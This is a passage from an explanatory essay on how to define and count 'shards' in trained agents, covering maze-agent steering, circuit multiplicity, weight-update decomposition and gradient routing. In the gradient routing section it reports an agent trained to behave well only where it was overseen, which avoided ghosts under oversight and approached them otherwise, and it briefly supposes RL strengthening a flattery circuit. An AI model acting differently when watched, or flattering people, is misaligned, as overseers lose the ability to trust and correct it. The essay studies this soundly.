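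The researchers then tried changing the level directly. They put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could take any of them first. It normally went for the blue key 93% of the time. When they changed the activations in the fourth layer, the agent could still find its way around, but it often went for a different key. Adding 4.8 to every activation sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in up to 52% of trials.

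They explain this by pointing to how activations change during a game. Strongly negative values mark the areas the agent still has to visit, and the values near an object rise toward zero once the agent has collected it. Adding a constant makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key would already be gone. In a further test, they set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to make the agent avoid an arm, whatever was there.

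The researchers used sparse autoencoders to check whether the channels in the third and fourth layers mixed together separate units for each target. Like the channels, single features from the autoencoders could redirect the agent to several different objects. The first layer did contain specialized detectors, including five channels that each identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, but later layers combined their signals.

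If we counted shards by location, this agent would have one shard for all four targets. If we counted by outcome, it could have four, or one that steers toward whichever target comes next. If we counted by history, the number would depend on whether collecting a key is a reinforcement event of its own or a step toward the gem.

The agent may also be an unusual case. In training, it always needed the keys in the same order, so its targets never competed the way the cheese and the corner did. A single computation for "go to the next object" would have been enough. The researchers studied one game and a small network, and most of the results come from a single point in training. The large offsets also produce activations outside the network's normal range. Small offsets in the second layer had unpredictable effects. Adding 0.3 favored the red key, while adding 0.4 sharply increased how often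 the agent chose the gem. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within their normal range.

The study is a problem for the view that a shard is a set of channels, but less so for the additive model, because later layers could convert one channel's strength into several gates.

### Components with a joint effect

To count shards by joint effect, we would treat components that produce a behavior together as one shard, wherever they are in the network. Researchers already do something similar when they search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce a particular behavior.

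Such searches often have more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that every possible circuit could be checked. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for two different algorithms, each in several places.

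The same problem occurs in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, where the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words seemed to share one mechanism, even though they looked different. The connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance.

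Makou and colleagues also trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their method detected this, so it can find separate mechanisms in at least simple cases. Their results depended on where they drew a circuit's boundary. Keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Different circuits are not always interchangeable, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different reasonable choices of method produced different circuits, which did not do the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It also finds that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing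 their values with ones from other inputs.

If researchers found two groups of components that each made a mouse seek cheese, they would need to test whether each group works in the other's contexts, and use more than one kind of ablation, before concluding that the mouse had two cheese-shards.

### Different shards, same behavior

Behavior cannot settle the count either. Suppose we know every logit the baby assigns to going for the juice or the adult, and we also know that the additive model is correct. We can write the logits as a table Z, with a row for each context and a column for each action. Z is then the product of a table of gates G and a table of bids B. With the numbers from the earlier example,

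$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

In Z, the top row is for visible juice, the bottom row is for hidden juice, and the left column is for going to the juice. In the table of gates, the left column belongs to the juice-shard and the right column to the adult-shard. In the table of bids, the top row belongs to the juice-shard and the bottom row to the adult-shard.

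Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Inserting both between the gates and the bids changes nothing:

$$Z=GB=(GM)(M^{-1}B)$$

But GM is a new table of gates and M⁻¹B is a new table of bids. If M has the rows (1.25, 0) and (−0.5, 2), the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.4 & 0\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

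The baby now has one shard that is active only when juice is visible and bids 2.4 for it. Her other shard is always fully active and bids 0.6 for the juice and 1 for the adult. Every logit is the same as before, so we could not tell the two accounts apart by observing her choices in these contexts. Some matrices only reorder the shards or double a gate while halving the bids, which is harmless, but most mix the shards together.

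Further constraints would narrow the choice:

- **Non-negative gates.** If M has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the second shard gets a gate of −0.5 when juice is visible, so it opposes the actions it bids for. A ban on negative gates rules this out, but it allows both of the accounts above.
- **Sparsity.** We could prefer the account with the most zeros, but each has two. In the original, both are in the bids, so each shard favors only one thing. In the alternative, one is in the gates, so one shard is sometimes completely inactive. The better account depends on which kind of simplicity we expect. With many more contexts and actions, such ties should be less common.
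- **Causal separability.** We could require that an experimenter be able to switch off each shard by itself. With the juice hidden, switching off the original juice-shard would lower the baby's probability of looking for juice from 0.40 to 0.27. Switching off the visible-juice shard would have no effect, because it is already inactive.

Causal separability is the most useful constraint, but it can fail if the network spreads both gates across the same units. An experimenter could then remove the juice-shard by subtracting one pattern of activations, or the visible-juice shard by subtracting another, and both predictions would be correct. The test is more convincing if the parts also change independently without such careful editing, for example if further training changes one but not the other.

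Even the number of shards can depend on the constraints. The baby's choices depend only on the difference between her two logits, which is 2 when the juice is visible and −0.4 when it is hidden. A single shard that bids 1 for the juice could produce both differences, with a gate of 2 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. If gates cannot be negative, she needs at least two shards.

Larger tables can have the same problem. In one example, four snacks are arranged in a ring, and each of four contexts adds 1 to the logits of a different pair of neighbors. Three shards can reproduce this table if gates or bids can be negative, but otherwise it takes four.

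Networks that learn the same task can also differ in how many parts they use. Chan trained four small transformers to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, using the same data and settings but different random starting points. Such networks solve the task by combining waves of several frequencies. Three of the networks relied on four main frequencies, and the other relied on three. He reports that a different type of network used up to 50.

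### Fragments of any policy

Chan's more basic objection is that people can almost always divide an agent into "policy fragments", even if it rationally maximizes a single utility function. Suppose such an agent wants only juice. It grabs a pouch in front of it, turns around for one behind it and opens the fridge when it has none. Each of these fragments applies in a certain context and influences decisions, so each fits Chan's own short definition of a shard. Finding such fragments would therefore not support shard theory over its rivals.

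Chan thinks the more distinctive claim is that different shards care about different things, as the names "juice-shard" and "candy-shard" suggest. He doubts it, partly because it does not match his experience of his own mind. The commenter he was answering thought of shards more as patterns of thought than as values, and gave the example of a person who reads a proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers and learns a series of associations that each step of the argument triggers. These associations would be contextually activated and could be combined into larger routines, but they do not obviously involve wanting anything.

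The objection is correct about the short functional definitions. A defender of shard theory would have to show that the fragments can change independently. If the agent that wants only juice came to value something else instead, it should stop grabbing, stop turning and stop opening the fridge all at once, because it derives all three from the same goal. In an agent made of separately reinforced parts, an experimenter might be able to remove one tendency and leave the others. But the parts of a single juice-shard could also be removed separately, so the experiment would be better for ruling out a single maximizer than for showing where one shard ends.

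### Dense regions

Alternatively, shards may have no sharp boundaries. In an early forum comment, one of shard theory's developers pointed out that we can describe a three-layer transformer as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other. Training would proceed identically either way. We could even divide the network's weights into any groups and call each group an agent.

Some divisions become more informative if parts of the network specialize. Suppose training rewards a model for manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people, and a different layer handles each task. If credit assignment were perfect, a reward for math would change only the math layer, and the other layers would never learn to value solving math problems. We could then reasonably describe the model as three agents with different values.

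Real networks specialize less neatly and credit assignment is noisy, so the commenter expected a continuous spread of computations that implement values, in which shards would be the dense regions. Someone who had written about similar "agenty subparts" replied that the two ideas seemed basically the same. This person called a part "agenty" if it was useful to describe it as having goals, which also implies fluid boundaries.

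This would explain why a family-shard can contain parts with different aims, and why it is hard to say whether a taste for apple juice is separate from a taste for sweet drinks. But density depends on distance, so the proposal needs a measure of how similar two computations are, just as the historical definition needs one for events. It also needs a scale, which sets how close neighboring computations must be to be grouped together. If five computations lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 5 and 12, grouping neighbors less than 2 apart gives three shards, less than 4 apart gives two, and less than 8 apart gives one.

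One could choose a number of groups that stays the same over a wide range of cutoffs. Here, there are two groups for any cutoff above 3 and up to 7, but three only for cutoffs above 1 and up to 3. Nobody has applied such a procedure to the computations in a trained agent, and the commenter did not suggest how to measure the distances.

### When the count matters

A concept can be useful without sharp boundaries. People may disagree about whether two nearby peaks are one mountain or two, but they can still predict that it will be colder at the top. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes a similar view of networks, rejecting the idea that a network has one true decomposition and arguing that decompositions should be judged by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic standard, though they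 suggest stricter criteria for anyone who thinks an explanation should be unique.

Many of shard theory's claims do well by this standard. The prediction that a mouse will seek cheese mainly in places like those where it earned rewards does not depend on whether it has one cheese-shard or several. Claims about shards forming coalitions, or about one shard taking control, depend more on the count. One commenter warned that a highly correlated group of shards could control an agent's behavior if it had enough of the total weight. Counted differently, that group would be a single powerful shard.

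Whether this is only a difference in wording depends on how bids combine. Suppose the juice-shard bids 3 for the juice, the adult-shard bids 2 for the adult, and both are fully active. We could instead describe the juice-shard as two shards that each bid 1.5. If bids add up, the juice still gets 3, and the baby behaves the same either way. But if only the strongest single bid counts, the adult wins by 2 to 1.5 under the second description. In a brain that selects actions this way, what counts as one shard depends on how the brain works, and a researcher who grouped the bids wrongly would predict the wrong action.

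## Defining shards by weights and training updates

In a short 2025 forum post, Jacob Drori suggested using an algorithm to group computations into shards instead of grouping them by hand. To turn Pope and Turner's definition into code, he had to choose exact meanings for "contextually activated computations" and "similar historical reinforcement events". He called his choices somewhat arbitrary, and he applied them only to artificial networks because people seemed more complicated.

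His proposal has four steps:

1. Treat a computation as a direction in weight space. The weights of a network with a million weights are a point in a space with a million dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of a million numbers, which specifies how much to change each weight relative to the others.
2. Record how each update changes the weights during reinforcement learning.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these changes.
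4. Call each of the autoencoder's decoder vectors a shard.

There seems to be no published attempt to run this experiment.

### Sorting updates with a sparse autoencoder

Like the sparse autoencoders in the maze studies, Drori's would learn to reproduce its input by adding up a few vectors from a large set. In a common version, an autoencoder of this kind computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

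Here x is the input, which in Drori's proposal is a list of weight changes. The encoder turns it into a list of numbers f, called latents, and the ReLU function replaces any negative ones with 0. Each latent has its own decoder vector d, and the output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent. The autoencoder is trained to match its input while keeping most latents at 0.

The baby who learned to reach for juice provides a small example. Her choice depended on four weights, and these are the changes from her first two rewards:

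| | Juice | Pouch | Sweetness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice from a pouch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Juice from a cup | 0.35 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Suppose the autoencoder has decoder vectors A = (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 0). The pouch update is 0.5 A + 0.5 B, and the cup update is about 0.35 A. Drori counts two updates as similar if they activate the same latent, so these two are similar because both activate the latent for A. The pouch update also belongs to a second group because it activates the latent for B. A would be a shard for sweet juice and B a shard for pouches.

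This gives "similar" a definite meaning without anyone having to choose which features of the events to compare. But the result depends on which vectors the autoencoder learns. It could instead have learned (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5, 0), which reproduce the same two updates more sparsely, with only one active latent each. The two events would then no longer count as similar. With ten drinks and ten containers, an autoencoder could learn 20 decoder vectors for the separate drinks and containers, or 100 for the combinations, so someone has to choose how many it may have.

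A sparse autoencoder of this kind also needs separate latents for strengthening and weakening the same tendency, because its latents cannot be negative. If juice later made the baby ill and an update reversed A, the autoencoder would need another decoder vector for −A. Counting both vectors as shards would be odd, since they change the same tendency.

### Storage, size and sparsity

Drori names three obstacles, one of which is storage. A full-precision update to a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, so 400 would take up about 11 terabytes. He suggests recording only a small subset of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the model so that only the latest updates have to be stored.

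The autoencoder would also be enormous. Each decoder vector needs a number for every weight in the model, so 10,000 of them would contain 70 trillion numbers. One remedy is to restrict the vectors to low-rank matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size is the product of one column and one row, so it can be specified with 8,192.

Finally, a reasonably small number of decoder vectors, such as 100, may not be enough to reconstruct an update. Drori was hopeful that it would be, partly because many people expect reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken just a few circuits that a language model already has.

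There could also be too few examples. With 400 updates and 10,000 decoder vectors, the autoencoder could give each update its own vector, which would not show which updates are similar. Recording a separate change for each episode would provide more examples. It would also fit the definition of a shard better, because one update usually averages over many episodes and so mixes many reinforcement events.

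### How sparse are the updates?

Drori's other reason for optimism was *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% the same. In two cases, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but let only the previously changed weights vary. The resulting models matched the originals in 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights.

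Drori needs a different kind of sparsity. An update that changes 20% of 7 billion weights still changes 1.4 billion of them. If those changes varied independently from one update to the next, 100 decoder vectors could not describe them even approximately. But an update that changed every weight could be a multiple of a single decoder vector.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models they checked. This is still compatible with low-rank decoder vectors, because the researchers measured the total change over a whole training run, and many rank-one updates can add up to a full-rank matrix.

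Later studies attribute much of the sparsity to rounding. Language models commonly use the bfloat16 number format, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of rounded weights did not change after a single update, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 would need roughly 13 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up.

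Sending only the visible changes from one computer to another reduced the data for each update of a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. Storing updates this way would distort Drori's data, though it would take less space. If 13 updates each pushed a weight up slightly, the change would appear only in the last update, and the autoencoder would associate it with the wrong rewards.

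Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for whether a bfloat16 weight had changed and found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the proportion of unchanged weights gradually falls as training continues.

A more important result for shards is that models trained differently from the same starting point changed many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such models, which differed in training data and algorithm. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in either. In one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for randomly placed changes. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the starting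 model, regardless of what was rewarded. Decoder vectors might reflect this shared pattern as well as differences between reinforcement events, although the sizes and signs of the changes could still separate the events.

### Splitting a network's weights into parts

Drori took the idea that computations are directions in weight space from a family of methods called parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest of the three methods he mentions, attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few parts as possible for any one input. The paper's example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved could be scattered over several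 layers, but together they would form one vector in weight space. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the most important parts and adjusts them until the output matches the full network's. This takes a lot of computation because every part is as large as the whole network. The researcher also has to guess in advance how many parts an input will need.

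*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids both problems. Its method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each piece is for a given input. It multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and trains the pieces to keep the output the same. High predictions are penalized, so a piece gets a high value only if the network needs it.

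They tested this on a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them. Each column of its weight matrix handles one input, so the correct answer is known. The method had 20 pieces available but used only five, one for each column. The average cosine similarity between the pieces and the columns was 1.000, so they pointed in the same directions.

The third method, L3D, is the closest to Drori's experiment because it decomposes gradients instead of the weights themselves. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, describe how it works:

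1. Run the network on an input, and pick the output for another input as a reference.
2. Calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the difference between the two outputs.
3. Repeat this for many pairs, and learn a set of low-rank directions from which a few can approximately reconstruct each result.

On a similar toy network with five inputs, L3D found five directions that were nearly parallel to the correct ones, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the outputs for inputs that used that direction. L3D's directions can have positive or negative strengths, so a single vector could represent both strengthening and weakening a taste for juice. To run Drori's experiment with L3D, a researcher would replace L3D's gradients with reinforcement-learning updates.

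These toy networks are far simpler than anything that might contain a juice-shard. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) later decomposed a small language model with 67 million weights. Their new method also searches for the combinations of ablations that do the most damage. This matters because two pieces can cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing only one does.

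The decomposition used about 10,000 rank-one pieces, of which an average of 205 were important for each token (a word or part of a word). When the researchers kept only these pieces, the model performed only as well as the original had after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out a good deal. The model had also learned only to predict text, so it is a borderline case for the historical definition.

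### Building separate parts on purpose

Researchers can also create separable parts during training instead of looking for them afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, including Turner, 2024) controls which parts of a network learn from which data. The network processes every input normally, but a mask blocks the resulting training update from reaching certain parts.

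They tried this with an agent on a 5×5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but the training process could only sometimes check which of the two it had reached. The agent could see in advance which squares had this oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

The agent's network had two parts called experts, and a gating network that determined how much each contributed. The logits came from a weighted average of the experts' outputs, which amounts to the additive model of bidding with gates that sum to 1. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, the update changed the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and trained the gate to favor the diamond expert. The ghost expert learned from ghosts in the same way. In episodes without oversight, the update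 could change the whole network.

After training, the researchers made the agent rely on the diamond expert. It then headed for diamonds even when neither square was under oversight. The method worked to some extent with an oversight level of only 1%, and at 5% it worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. One of those methods gave the agent 1 point for reaching either square, but took away a point if it reached a ghost under oversight. That agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

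The diamond expert would do well on most of the tests for a shard, since it steers toward one outcome in many different grids and the agent can still navigate when the ghost expert is off. But the researchers supplied both the experts and the labels that determined which rewards were "similar". The agent, like the robots with built-in behaviors, therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary training produces separate motives.

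Gradient routing has a side effect, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, that is more relevant to that question. In a language model, they restricted the updates for the word "California" to a single activation in several layers. After training, that activation was also associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words, although they had not routed those words. Their explanation is that once part of the model has learned something useful, it also helps with related data, which leaves less for other parts to learn.

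If absorption also happens without routing, we would expect similar reinforcement events to strengthen the same computation, as Pope and Turner's definition supposes. Absorption did not appear in a different modular design, where only one module per layer was active at a time, so it may depend on the parts being able to contribute to the same decision.

### Could a direction in weight space be a shard?

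A shard becomes active in certain contexts, whereas a trained network's weights are the same in all of them. But the effect of a weight change can still depend on context. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations x by a weight matrix W. After one rewarded action, a simple policy-gradient update changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,R\,\delta\,x^{\top}$$

where η is the step size, R is the reward and δ specifies how the layer's outputs would have to change to make the action more probable. This is a rank-one matrix. When the layer later receives another input x′, the update changes its output by

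$$\Delta W\,x'=\eta\,R\,(x\cdot x')\,\delta$$

The term x · x′ measures the overlap between the two inputs, as it does in the formula for how a reward changes a gate. If the overlap is zero, the update has no effect on this layer's output.

A direction in weight space can be contextually activated, though its context may be very broad. In the 2026 language model, one piece mattered mainly for the word "it", while another mattered for 99.8% of tokens.

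Steering toward an outcome is harder to establish, because δ makes an action more probable regardless of its outcome. If a mouse turns left and finds cheese, the update makes turning left more likely in similar situations. Across many mazes, the left and right turns might cancel out and leave a decoder vector for going toward cheese. But the autoencoder could just as well learn one vector for "left" and another for "right", which would resemble the maze network's direction channels. Some decoder vectors might only help the network detect walls.

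Researchers could subtract a decoder vector from the trained weights and watch what the mouse does in different mazes. The maze network would be a good place to start, because it has only 3.5 million weights. A full-precision update would take 14 megabytes, and 1,000 decoder vectors would contain 3.5 billion numbers.

Even a vector that passed this test might be only part of a shard, since an update contains only what changed. Suppose a language model already has a circuit for flattering people, and reinforcement learning makes it active more often by adjusting its gate. Drori's method would find the adjustment to the gate, but Pope and Turner would presumably count the flattery circuit itself as part of the shard. Researchers could look for the rest of the shard by decomposing the final weights and checking which pieces depend on the adjusted gate.

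The number of shards would also remain uncertain. Methods that describe a network with a dictionary of features often split one feature into several when the dictionary gets larger, as in the example of juice from pouches and cups. Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features for the same language model. They found that 57.0% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one counterpart in the larger one. For their own method, the figure was 2.7% when they made eight times as many pieces available.

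Their method resists splitting one real mechanism into many overlapping pieces, because the pieces have to add up to the network's weights and the unimportant ones have to be removable in any combination. If it did split a mechanism this way, leaving several of the pieces on at once would make the output too large. Drori's decoder vectors have no such constraints, so his definition could produce more shards with a larger autoencoder.

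Repeating a decomposition can produce different pieces even when the number of pieces is fixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated theirs from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between each piece and its closest counterpart was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. Researchers running Drori's experiment could check for this by training several autoencoders of different sizes on the same updates and seeing which decoder vectors recur.
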